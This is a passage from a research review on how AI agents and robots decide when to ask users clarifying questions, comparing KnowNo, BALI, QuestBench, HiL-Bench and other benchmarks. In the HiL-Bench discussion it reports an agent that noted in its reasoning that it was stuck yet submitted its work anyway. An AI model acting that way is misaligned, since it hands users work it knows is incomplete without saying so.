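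This rule doesn't account for the consequences of a mistake. A robot that can't tell whether the user wants red or white sauce may ask even if its next step is to boil the pasta water, which both dishes need. Under the one-preference rule, the answer would have no value yet. Ghose and colleagues describe the robot as comparing the expected information gain with the burden of interrupting, but in their formula, whether the robot asks depends only on its current uncertainty. The expected gain affects only which question it asks.

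BALI was tested in 967 simulated cooking sessions. The simulated user had one of 30 recipes in mind, mentioned two preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and took turns with the robot. The robot didn't know the list of recipes. A recipe took about 23 steps on average, and any extra step counted as the robot's mistake.

| Method | Mistakes per session | Share of steps at which its best guess was right |
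|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.1 | 56% |
| Large language model alone | 11.4 | 45% |
| User's actions alone | 11.8 | 50% |
| GOOD, an earlier method that uses dialogue alone | 13.4 | 57% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions, small model | 4.1 | 75% |
| BALI with questions, large model | 3.1 | 79% |

Most of the improvement came without questions. When it asked none, BALI identified the recipe barely more often than GOOD did but made far fewer mistakes, probably because it plans ahead and favours actions that suit several likely recipes.

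When the system could ask questions, it averaged 1.94 per session and made 0.8 to 1.8 fewer mistakes, depending on the language model. Each question saved about 0.4 to 0.9 of a step on average. If wasted steps were the only concern, a question would be worth asking only if answering it were less trouble than one extra step in the kitchen. That seems likely for a question like "red or white sauce?", but less likely when the person's hands are full.

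Ghose and colleagues report that when the robot could ask questions, its last wrong guess came 6% to 7% of the way through a session on average. That would make its best guess right at least 93% of the time, which conflicts with the reported 75% to 79%. They tried the system with real people only three times, and it took 12 to 14 seconds to compute each step.

### What proof adds to the bill

An agent may have a good plan long before it can prove that the plan is good. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2009) measured this delay. Its agent knows how the world works but has only a range for how much the user values each action in each state. It asks "Is this worth at least b?", where b is the midpoint of a range, so each yes or no halves that range.

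After each answer, the agent chooses the policy f with the smallest maximum regret:

min over f of max over r and g of [V(g, r) − V(f, r)]

Here r is any set of values that fits the answers so far, g is any rival policy, and V is how much a policy is worth under those values. The maximum regret is the most the user could lose because the agent chose f. The agent next asks about a value that is still uncertain and that matters often to f or its strongest rival.

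In tests on 20 randomly generated problems with 50 unknown values each and simulated answers, the agent had a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 questions. It needed more questions to prove that the policy was near-optimal, and just under 100 on average to bring the maximum regret to zero. Many of the later questions provided assurance about the policy without noticeably improving it. Even at the end, the agent had removed only about a third of its original uncertainty, because it never asked about most of the values.

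The agent had no basis for stopping at 50, because only the researchers had the true values that showed its policy was near-optimal. The agent could calculate only how bad the policy might be, its maximum regret. It could stop once that fell below a level the user would accept, which would put a firm limit on the user's loss without requiring the agent to estimate any probabilities.

### Guaranteeing a success rate

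The one-preference rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. If the real chance is 30% but the robot estimates 5%, it leaves the pot dirty, for an average penalty of 3, when the penalty for asking was only 1. Language models are often overconfident in this way. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's confidence without assuming it is accurate. It can guarantee how often the agent will be right over many cases, but not that it will be right in any particular one.

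*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach to robots that plan with language models. Its system, KnowNo, has the model propose four possible next steps and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a probability. KnowNo treats an option as plausible if its probability is above a cut-off, which it sets using past requests where someone has marked the right option.

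For example, suppose there are 19 past requests and the target is 85%. The robot takes the probability that the model gave to the right option in each request and sorts these 19 numbers from highest to lowest. Counting the new request makes 20, and 85% of 20 is 17, so the robot uses the 17th number as the cut-off. If the new request comes from the same mix as the old ones, the probability of its right option is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least an 85% chance of being at or above the cut-off.

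Suppose the cut-off is 0.2 and the user says "place the bowl in the microwave". The model gives the plastic bowl 0.55, the metal bowl 0.30 and every other option less than 0.2. Both bowls pass the cut-off, so the robot asks which one the user means. If only the plastic bowl had passed, the robot would have used it without asking.

The guarantee holds even with a poor model. If the model often gives the right option a low probability, the cut-off drops, more options remain and the robot asks more often. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each past task by the step at which the model gave the right option its lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the whole task. They also make the cut-off slightly stricter, in case the past requests happen to be unrepresentative.

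Two experiments compared KnowNo with a simpler method that adds options, most likely first, until their probabilities reach a chosen total. That total was set so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, and in the other, a mobile robot worked in an office kitchen.

| Experiment and target | Method | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
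|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, 75% | KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Sorting food, 75% | Simpler method | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Sorting food, 75% | Never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Office kitchen, 85% | KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Office kitchen, 85% | Simpler method | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Office kitchen, 85% | Never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |

KnowNo met both targets for choosing the right plan, but it completed only 76% of the kitchen tasks because the guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. When sorting food, it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials and still failed in about a quarter of them.

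These figures don't include the answers needed beforehand. Ren and colleagues used 400 marked examples. For tasks with several steps, these took about four hours to prepare. They suggest that a household robot could collect examples from its owner, but the owner would then have to answer hundreds of questions before benefiting.

### What an 85% guarantee leaves open

A robot can meet an 85% success target and still get most ambiguous requests wrong. Suppose 80% of requests are clear and the robot always gets them right, while the other 20% are ambiguous and it gets only a quarter of them right. Its overall success rate is exactly 85%, but a user who makes an ambiguous request has only a 25% chance of getting what they wanted.

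The guarantee also depends on new requests resembling the old ones. If the robot moves to another household, or its owner starts giving vaguer instructions, the old cut-off may no longer be right. The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) adds that the method's statistical assumption is less plausible when a task has a sequence of steps.

The robot may also miss a wish that isn't among its options. If someone forgets to mention milk, the four options may all be ways of making black tea. The robot then asks only if "an option not listed here" passes the cut-off, alone or alongside another option. If the model gives that option a low probability, the robot serves black tea, and the result counts towards the permitted 15% of failures.

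Finally, KnowNo assumes that the user always answers correctly. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) notes that KnowNo therefore does nothing to make its questions easy to answer.

### Newer versions of the method

Harder tests have exposed another weakness. For *AmbiK*, Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions, such as pouring coffee into "a mug" when there is a glass one and a ceramic one, and paired each with a clear version. They tested KnowNo and two related methods with four language models. In most of these tests, the robot either always asked or never asked, whether or not the instruction was ambiguous. Having the model label its own best option "certain" or "uncertain" usually worked better.

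The models, which included GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are now old, and newer ones may do better. But even with better models, a guaranteed success rate is weak evidence that a robot's questions are useful, because a robot that always asks can meet any target.

Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros (2025) point out in *CoFineLLM* that higher targets let more options pass the cut-off, so the robot has to ask more often. Their remedy is to recalculate the cut-off repeatedly while training the model. The method penalises the model when a wrong option passes, but only if the right one passes too, so the model learns to find the right action before it learns to rule out the others. In their robot planning experiments, the robot needed help less often than with other training methods.

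*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) is about robots that can't always carry out the plan they choose. The robot generates ten possible movements, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A model then compares these descriptions with the request, with "none of the above" as an extra option. If only one movement passes the cut-off, the robot performs it. If several options pass, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" passes, the robot asks a person to guide its arm and learns from the correction.

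The model also has to list what the user might have meant before it rates the options. Suppose someone asks the robot to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", and all ten candidate movements use the right-hand hole. A model that rates the movements directly tends to approve them, but it gives more weight to "none of the above" if it first lists the possibility that the user is left-handed.

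KnowNo is designed to keep at least one acceptable option, while Yuan and colleagues try to keep them all so that the robot doesn't choose for the user without asking. They set a target of 85% and tested the robot on putting a cup in the correct one of two bins. With ambiguous instructions, it succeeded in 50% of trials when it used a model without a calibrated cut-off, 65% when it could ask questions, and 80% after it had also learned from corrections. With clear instructions included, the final figure was 85%. Each percentage for ambiguous instructions comes from only 20 trials, and the results fell slightly short of the target in a simulation and in a harder task with a block. The guarantee also depends on the robot correctly predicting and describing the results of its movements.

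*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that turn images and instructions directly into movements. It sets the threshold for calling an expert by running complete tasks and checking whether they succeed. This suits robots better than judging each movement separately, because a small early error can ruin the rest of the task.

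### Mistakes the user can and can't undo

If the user can easily undo a mistake, the agent should usually guess, because L is small and the agent learns from the correction what it would otherwise have asked. A robot that fetches the ingredients for white sauce when the user wanted red wastes a minute, but then knows which sauce to make. For larger tasks, the agent can follow Horvitz's advice to do less when unsure, but do it correctly, because a partial step is easier to correct than a finished job.

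A guaranteed success rate suits frequent, similar tasks in which failures are annoying but bearable. A user who makes ten requests a day can decide whether one or two failures a day are acceptable. The guarantee protects poorly against disasters, partly because it counts every failure equally, whether the robot brings the wrong soda or puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Ivanova and colleagues note that later work on KnowNo accounts for the risk of each action.

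The number of examples also limits how high the target can be. With 400 examples, the basic method can't guarantee more than about 99.75%. A target of 99.9% needs at least 999 examples. With fewer, the robot has to keep every option and always ask.

Comparing the expected harm of guessing with the burden of asking is hard when a mistake would be irreversible. If a greenhouse fire would be a million times as bad as asking a question, the robot should consider asking when the chance of a fire is one in 10,000, but not when it is one in ten million. Nobody can estimate such small chances reliably from a few conversations. A logical guarantee avoids the need for this estimate by requiring the robot either to find a plan that protects the lamps or to get permission to put them at risk. The robot still has to know that the lamps exist and that water can break them.

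An agent can apply different standards within the same task. It can act on a guess when the user can reverse the step, and otherwise require either an answer or a plan that is safe whatever the answer would be. A bank's chatbot could schedule a rent payment on a guess if the tenant has time to cancel it, but should ask before sending the money.

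## Can language models find the unstated goal by asking?

The planning methods work only if someone describes the world as a list of facts and actions, but a language model can start from an ordinary request. Its training data already covers everyday facts, such as that tea contains water, and it can phrase questions that anyone can answer. Sikes and Sreedharan tested whether language models can find the goals that a user left unstated.

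### Hidden goals in planning problems

Sikes and Sreedharan generated 500 problems, 100 in each of five planning domains. Three of these, Blocksworld, Driverlog and Rovers, were also used to test the original goal-alignment algorithm. The other two were Childsnack, which involves making sandwiches for children, and Satellite, in which satellites take images of targets.

The true goal in each problem had two to six facts. The researchers randomly deleted one to five of these to produce the stated goal, leaving an average of two stated facts and two or three hidden ones. They also gave the simulated user two to four false beliefs about the starting state, so that the user's plan worked only in the user's own model.

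A language model then received the plan, the stated goal, the available actions and both versions of the starting state. It had to name every fact in the true goal. An answer was fully correct only if it named all of these facts and no others.

In the first experiment, Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B, Mistral-Small-24B and Llama-3.3-70B all answered without asking a question. This is weak evidence about how they behave in ordinary use, because the prompts told them to give a final answer and nobody was there to reply.

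In the second experiment, the models received a prompt to write questions for the user. Gemma wrote two on average, Qwen four and Mistral six. A fifth model, Deepseek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, played the user and answered the questions. The model that had written the questions then read the answers and named the goals.

Each experiment used two wordings. The second stated outright that the goal was incomplete and that parts of it might be impossible. The table shows the share of fully correct answers, first without clarifying questions and then with them.

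| Domain | Gemma, first wording | Gemma, second wording | Qwen, first wording | Qwen, second wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% → 42% | 11% → 47% | 19% → 27% | 18% → 28% |
| Childsnack | 20% → 18% | 17% → 22% | 24% → 13% | 20% → 11% |
| Driverlog | 31% → 32% | 16% → 30% | 39% → 31% | 33% → 36% |
| Rovers | 22% → 21% | 13% → 25% | 52% → 37% | 43% → 32% |
| Satellite | 4% → 8% | 1% → 10% | 12% → 11% | 1% → 11% |

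Averaged over the five domains, Gemma improved from 18% to 24% with the first wording and from 12% to 27% with the second. Qwen dropped from 29% to 24% with the first wording and hardly changed with the second. Mistral finished enough problems for a comparison only in Blocksworld, where it rose from 3% to 7% with one wording and to 15% with the other. Llama failed to finish most problems and was not included in the second experiment.

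Much of Qwen's decline came from inventing goals. With the first wording, the share of Rovers problems in which it found all the hidden facts fell only slightly when it asked questions, from 56% to 52%. But the share of its answers that included facts the user didn't want rose from 5% to 34%. Unwanted facts were also more common after questions in 20 of the 22 comparisons between answers with and without them.

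According to the paper, an unwanted fact should make an answer wrong on the hidden-facts measure too, but the figures contradict this. Mistral reportedly found exactly the right hidden facts in 33% of one set of Blocksworld answers and added unwanted facts in 88% of the same set. These add up to more than 100%, so the scoring must have counted some answers with unwanted facts as correct.

The study counts an invented goal and a missed goal equally as mistakes. For a planning agent, an invented goal is usually the smaller problem, though it may lead the agent to wrongly report that a task is impossible.

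### A simulated user who hadn't seen the plan

Deepseek received the true goal and the questions, but not the plan or either description of the problem. Most of the questions were about how the plan related to the goal. In one Rovers problem, for example, a model asked whether the user wanted an image of a certain objective, because the plan included calibrating for it. Deepseek could check whether the image was on its list of goals. It could not determine why the plan contained a particular step, but it often offered an explanation anyway.

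Some of the answering model's replies were false or misleading. It claimed that holding one block would let the robot move the others freely, although the robot can hold only one block at a time. It sometimes replied that there were no goals beyond those already listed, apparently failing to account for the other model being unable to see its list. If the other model accepted that answer, it would have no reason to look for hidden goals.

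At other times Deepseek was too helpful and listed every fact in the true goal. The other model then only had to copy the list, so a correct answer doesn't show that its questions were good. Real users won't reliably produce such a list.

The models also had to write all their questions at once, so they couldn't follow up on an answer. Extra questions carried no penalty. Sikes and Sreedharan tested only fairly small open-weight models. The results therefore don't show how well the strongest models would do, or how few questions any model needs.

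Exhaustive questioning would have been a useful comparison. If the user answered truthfully, it would always find the true goal, but it might need dozens of questions, compared with the two Gemma asked.

### Problems with one missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) sets an easier task. Each problem lacks at most one necessary fact, and the model picks a question from a list. The missing fact is about the problem rather than what the user wants, but the model still has to decide whether to ask and what to ask about.

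In the planning version, a robot has to rearrange blocks in as few steps as possible, starting from a state the model only partly knows. Suppose the robot needs block b, and the model doesn't know whether block d is on top of it. If d is there, the robot has to move it first, so the best plan depends on the answer and the model should ask. If the best plan is the same whatever the unknown facts are, the correct choice is "No questions needed". The task requires the shortest plan because a robot in Blocksworld can always reach its goal somehow, so the model would otherwise have no need to ask.

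The planning problems offered 46 choices on average. The table compares four models with breadth-first search, a standard method that checks everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on, up to ten steps in this case.

| | Planning | Logic | School maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 47.3% | 37.4% | 84.7% |
| o1-preview | 42.3% | 49.9% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.5% | 27.4% | 86.8% |
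| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5% | 30.1% | 91.3% |
| Breadth-first search | 93.9% | 99.8% | 100% |

Instructions to reason step by step raised Claude's planning score to 34%, but reduced GPT-4o's to 16%.

A model that can solve a problem may still fail to choose the right clarifying question. Gemini chose the right question in only 54% of the planning problems that it could solve once it had the missing fact. The models also rarely expressed uncertainty. In a separate test, they could answer "not sure" if a planning problem lacked a necessary fact, and 41.8% of the problems did. Without step-by-step reasoning, Gemini, Claude and GPT-4o gave that answer in 1.4%, 4.6% and 0.7% of cases, respectively.

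### Problems with several missing facts

Li, Kim and Wang finished their tests in March 2025, so the models they tested are now old. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. It extended the logic and maths tasks to problems with several missing facts, but left out the planning task.

In the logic problems, the models almost always recognised that something was missing, judging only 0.6% of the incomplete problems to be complete. However, they underestimated how much was missing. When a problem lacked two facts, they guessed too low a number more than four times as often as too high a number. They also had trouble identifying the missing facts. No model picked exactly the right ones in more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% of those with three.

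In conversation, this led models to stop asking before they had enough information. The models solved the same logic problems when they received the missing facts at the start, so the problems weren't too hard for them. A planning agent avoids stopping too early because it checks after each answer whether a plan covers everything the user might want.

A poor first question did less harm in Huang and colleagues' study of logic problems with at least two missing facts. For 12 of the 14 models, conversations in which the first question was useless and the second useful ended with enough information nearly as often, within five percentage points, as those in which the first was useful. Models also tended to learn more when they spread the same number of questions over several turns than when they asked them all at once. This suggests that the models in Sikes and Sreedharan's study might have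 done better if they could have asked one question at a time.

### Why models answer too soon

In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) suspect that the usual training method discourages models from asking questions. People rank several possible next replies to a conversation, and developers train the model to produce replies like the preferred ones. Someone who sees only the next reply can't tell where a question would lead, so they may prefer a complete answer, even if it relies on a guess about what the user meant.

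They instead judge each reply by what happens later in the conversation. Suppose ten people ask who won the football championship, and six mean American football while four mean soccer. A direct answer about American football satisfies six of them. Asking which sport they mean and then answering correctly satisfies all ten, so the question ranks higher. If all ten meant the same sport, both replies would do equally well, and the direct answer would win the tie so that the model doesn't learn to ask needlessly.

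The researchers simulated these later turns using real search questions that different people had answered differently. They trained three small models. The table shows F1 scores, which are higher when a model gives more of the expected answers and fewer wrong ones.

| What the model does | Questions per request | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0 | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
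| Always asks, trained on ratings of single replies | 1 | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, trained on simulated later turns | 1 | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, trained on simulated later turns | About 0.6 | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Simulating later turns clearly taught the models to ask better questions, but it was less successful at teaching them when to ask. Llama 2 scored 24.3 when it chose which requests to ask about, which was 56% of them, and 23.4 when the researchers chose the same share at random. The experiment also doesn't confirm the researchers' explanation of why models answer too soon, because it compares the two training methods only in models that always ask.

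Other researchers reward good behaviour directly. When a problem has missing information, *Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) ranks asking first, giving a conditional answer second and declining to answer third. A bank's chatbot might give a conditional answer such as "if the rent isn't due until the end of the month, I suggest paying it then". The method also penalises unsupported assumptions. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives the model's trainers a list of the missing points in each request, and rewards the model for asking about them before it answers.

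### Coding agents that have to ask

Software is a useful test because automatic checks can show whether the finished program does what the client wanted. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 tasks built from real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. An agent reads an incomplete request, asks a simulated client any number of questions, and then writes the software without further help. Another model checks the client's replies before the agent sees them, which should prevent some of the faults in Deepseek's answers.

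The researchers tested two of the models under three conditions. The table shows how many of the 100 tasks each completed.

| | No questions | After asking questions | All requirements given at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | 49 | 75 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5 | 39 | 71 |

Asking questions closed 62% of the performance gap between incomplete and complete requests for GPT-5.6 Luna, and 52% for GLM-5.3 Flash. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, completed 67 tasks after asking questions.

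These results show what models can do when told to ask, as they were here. The scores don't penalise an agent for asking more questions than it needs.

The tasks assume that an agent can ask everything before it starts work. The original conversations between clients and freelancers partly support this, since an average of 69% of the requirements that came up after the initial request appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. But clients may change their minds when they see the work. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) simulates this with 75 coding tasks in which the user gives new instructions along the way.

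### Agents that decide for themselves when to ask

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) left the decision to the agent. They added three to five gaps or contradictions to each of 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks. One database task, for example, involves counting "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated person, who answers a question only if it is about one of these problems. The agent must resolve all of them to complete the task.

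In the table, a success means that at least one of three attempts worked. The last column is a rough estimate from the other results, assuming that each task has 3.8 gaps and each useful question resolves one.

| Model and type of task | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Gaps resolved | Useful questions | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% | 4.2 |
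| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% | 6.3 |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, database | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, programming | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% | 5.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, programming | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% | 2.9 |
| GPT-5.4, programming | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% | 1.9 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, programming | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% | 1.6 |

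The paper's text gives slightly different best success rates when agents had to ask, 38% for database tasks and 12% for programming. By either set of figures, the models did far worse than with full information.

Resolving most of the gaps isn't enough. If the chances are independent, an agent with a 61% chance of resolving each gap would resolve all four gaps in a task only about 14% of the time. Asking more questions doesn't always help. In the programming tasks, Claude asked the most questions but resolved about as many gaps as Gemini.

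The models also failed for different reasons. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from wrong assumptions. Claude sometimes wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, but submitted its work anyway.

Many gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. Claude resolved 11% of the gaps when it could read the database requests but couldn't look at the databases, compared with 61% when it could. A planning agent can find some gaps earlier by simulating the task, but only if its model of the world includes the relevant facts.

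Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, to ask clarifying questions. It received a reward of 0.3 for each useful question, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, it found more gaps with fewer wasted questions and completed more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other.

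This reward doesn't train a model to ask as few questions as possible. A useful question adds 0.3 and a useless one subtracts 0.1, so, leaving aside the final reward, a model gains on average by asking any question with more than a one in four chance of being useful. If users won't tolerate almost three useless questions for each useful one, the penalty needs to be larger.

The evidence for household and kitchen robots such as BALI and KnowNo comes mainly from simulations and small trials. We can't rank these systems against the coding agents, because an extra step in a recipe is a much smaller failure than a program that doesn't work.

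### How often agents ask in real use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzes a sample of 500,000 interactive sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it.

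In a separate sample, Claude offered the user a choice between approaches in 35% of its stops, which can bring out a preference the user hadn't mentioned. In another 13%, it stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request. The rest included requests for test results, passwords or approval. In the same sample, the most common reason users interrupted Claude was to supply missing technical context or correct something (32% of interruptions). Claude might have avoided some of these interruptions by asking first.

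These figures show that at least one widely used agent asks questions without being told to in each request. Anthropic trains Claude to ask when a task is ambiguous. But the figures don't measure how often Claude should have asked and didn't, especially when the user never noticed. Anthropic also warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect how often it asks. Claude itself sorted the stops into categories, which could also have introduced errors.

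Anthropic says that getting agents to pursue the goals users really want is "one of the harder unsolved problems in agent development", and that an agent can do this only if it knows when to stop and ask.

### Adding a planner

There is no guarantee that the coding agents and the models trained to ask have found every unstated goal. Their scores are averages over many tasks. KnowNo guarantees a success rate, but not success in any particular case.

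CLIPS and BALI combine language models with planning. But CLIPS doesn't ask questions, and neither checks that its plan would satisfy every goal the user might still have.

The *QuestBench* results suggest dividing the work between a planner and a language model. Breadth-first search found the right question in 94% of the planning problems, twice as often as the best language model. A planner could therefore choose the questions and decide when to stop, as in Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm. A language model could put each question into everyday words and translate the reply into a fact the planner can use.

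The guarantee would then depend on the translation. In Li, Wang and colleagues' tests, agents later misstated 2.8% to 6.4% of the hidden requirements that the client had fully explained. At that rate, an agent learning five requirements would misunderstand at least one in 13% to 28% of tasks, if the errors are independent. Yes-or-no questions about tea should cause fewer misunderstandings than software requirements. But if the language model records a "yes" as a "no", the planner may prove its plan is safe for a goal the user doesn't have.

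## What happens when the user answers wrongly or has no answer?

The exact methods treat every answer as true and final. Tulli and colleagues state this assumption, and Mechergui and Sreedharan's procedure depends on it because the agent takes a fact off its list after one answer and never asks about it again. Real users mishear questions, answer in a hurry and change their minds. Even the simulated user in Sikes and Sreedharan's tests sometimes answered that there were no further goals when there were.

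### What one wrong answer can do

In the kitchen with one lemon, the user wants lemon in their tea and doesn't care whether there is one in the bowl afterwards. Suppose the agent asks about the tea first and the user absent-mindedly says no. The agent drops lemon tea from its list, finds that it can achieve everything else, and serves plain tea, which passes its own check for success.

Suppose the agent asks about the bowl first and the user wrongly says yes. The agent then gets a truthful "yes" about the tea, finds that one lemon can't be used for both, and reports that the task is impossible. This mistake is easier to catch than the wrong "no", which gives the user no warning until they taste the tea. It is especially easy to catch if the agent names the two answers that conflict.

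The danger is the other way round when the agent asks for permission, as Zhang and colleagues' robot does.

| Question | After a wrong "yes" | After a wrong "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want this?" | The agent may report that a possible task is impossible | The agent may leave out something the user wanted |
| "May I change this?" | The agent may do damage | The agent may report that a possible task is impossible |

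A question's wording can cause a wrong answer. Mechergui and Sreedharan's sample question is whether the user would mind if the tea was not made with water. A "no" means the user doesn't need water, but someone in a hurry might say "no" to mean "no, don't leave out the water".

A needless question can also create a new risk. In the tea example, the robot can supply the good leaves, so it has no reason to ask about them. If it asks anyway and the user wrongly says no, it drops the good leaves from its goal and may use the poor ones. Mechergui and Sreedharan's program averaged 4.2 questions in this example, when one would have been enough, so there were several chances for this to happen. The agent could reduce the risk by trying to put the rejected facts back into its goal before it acts, and keeping any that fit. This would take more planning and perhaps more work for the robot, but no more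 questions.

### How errors add up

The table shows the chance that the agent ends up with the right answer about every fact, assuming that each answer has a 90% chance of being right and that errors are independent.

| Facts | One answer for each | Majority of three answers for each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| 22 | 0.10 | 0.54 |

Raising the chance of getting all five facts right from 0.59 to 0.87 takes 15 answers instead of five. The agent can skip the third answer about a fact whenever the first two agree, which lowers the average total to about 11. The thorough robot in Tulli and colleagues' tour scenario asked 22 questions. With that many facts, even 66 answers give the agent little better than an even chance of getting them all right.

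The 90% is only an illustration, because the 68.1% accuracy in that study doesn't show how well people report their own wishes.

Asking more questions can therefore weaken a guarantee as well as annoy the user. In the tea example, the one necessary answer has a 90% chance of being right. Asking about everything in Mechergui and Sreedharan's version of the kitchen takes at least eight answers, and the chance that all of them are right is at most 43%.

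However, the agent doesn't need every answer to be right. Suppose it asks 29 questions, its average in the slowest Rover problem. Suppose also that three are about things it can't provide, one is about the only unstated fact the user wants, and it can achieve all the others together. A wrong "yes" to any of the three would make it give up, and a wrong "no" to the one would make it drop something the user wanted. A wrong "yes" to any of the other 25 would only create extra work. The chance of avoiding a harmful error is 0.9^4, or 66%, while the chance that all 29 answers are right is only 5%.

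Repeating a question helps less than the table suggests, because people often make the same mistake again. Suppose half of the 10% error rate comes from misunderstandings that persist when the agent asks again, and half from random slips. Asking about each of five facts three times then gives the agent a 74% chance of getting them all right, compared with 87% if every error is a random slip. If every error is a persistent misunderstanding, the chance stays at 59% despite the ten extra questions.

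### A game with one lie

Mathematicians have studied a similar problem as a game, which Alfréd Rényi and Stanisław Ulam proposed independently. One player thinks of a number from 1 to n, and the other tries to find it with yes-or-no questions. The first player may lie, but only a fixed number of times. Osthus and Watkinson (2007), in *A simple solution to Ulam's liar game with one lie*, give a short proof of a result that Andrzej Pelc had found for the game with one lie. For even n, the number of questions needed is the smallest q for which

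n ≤ 2^q / (q + 1).

With q yes-or-no questions, there are 2^q possible series of answers. Each number fits q + 1 of them, one with no lie and one for a lie at each question. The questioner can succeed only if there are enough series that no two numbers have to share one. For a million numbers, this takes 25 questions, compared with 20 without lies.

With five possible wishes, the true goal could be any of 32, so nine questions are enough. With 22 wishes, 27 questions are enough. Asking about every wish three times would take 15 and 66 questions, respectively.

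For five wishes, the following procedure achieves this limit. The agent asks about each wish once, then reads the list back and asks whether it is right. If the user says yes, the agent can stop after six questions, because a mistake on the list would mean that the user had answered wrongly twice. If the user says no, either one of the five answers was wrong or the "no" was, which leaves six possibilities. The user has now made their one mistake, so three more questions are enough to find it.

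The saving depends on questions about several facts at once, which are harder to answer than questions about one. Checking a list of 22 wishes, for example, takes concentration. Assuming at most one mistake is also optimistic. If each answer has a 90% chance of being right, the chance of at most one mistake in nine answers is only 77%. A user who has misunderstood an item will also probably confirm it when the agent reads it back.

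### When any answer might be wrong

If there is no limit on the number of mistakes, the agent can't be certain which goal is right, but it can track each goal's probability with Bayes' rule. After each answer, it multiplies the probability of every goal that fits the answer by 0.9 and of every other goal by 0.1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. A single answer that contradicts a goal makes that goal less likely but doesn't rule it out.

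This changes how the agent should treat surprising answers. Suppose it assigns a 5% probability to the user wanting the robot to have used the ladder. After one "yes", the probability rises to only 32%, so the answer is still more likely to be a mistake than what the user wants. After a second, independent "yes", it rises to 81%. Mechergui and Sreedharan's agent would have declared the task impossible after the first "yes".

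To choose questions, the agent can use a method that *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) traces to Horstein. It asks the question that divides the current probability in half, so that "yes" and "no" are equally likely to point towards the truth. If each answer is wrong with probability p, finding one of n goals takes roughly

log₂ n / (1 − H(p)), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

*Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) compares this to sending a message through an unreliable channel. The numerator is the length of the message in bits, and the denominator is the number of bits that get through with each answer.

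| Chance that an answer is right | Questions needed for each one that perfect answers would take |
|---|---|
| 99% | 1.1 |
| 90% | 1.9 |
| 75% | 5.3 |
| 60% | 34 |

For five wishes and 90% accuracy, the formula gives about nine questions. The agent needs more questions to make the chance of a final error very small, as the extra terms in *Noisy (Binary) Searching* (2021) show.

A planning agent can rarely ask the fewest possible questions, because the best question may be whether the user's complete set of wishes is among 16 particular combinations, which nobody could answer in ordinary conversation.

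If the agent has to ask about one fact at a time, the number of questions depends on what it needs to know. Suppose it only wants to find out whether the user wants any of n things it can't provide. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Noisy Computing of the OR and MAX Functions*, prove that the average number of questions for a small chance of error δ is close to

n ln(1/δ) / [(1 − 2p) ln((1 − p)/p)].

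With 90% accuracy and δ at 1%, this is about 2.6 questions for each thing.

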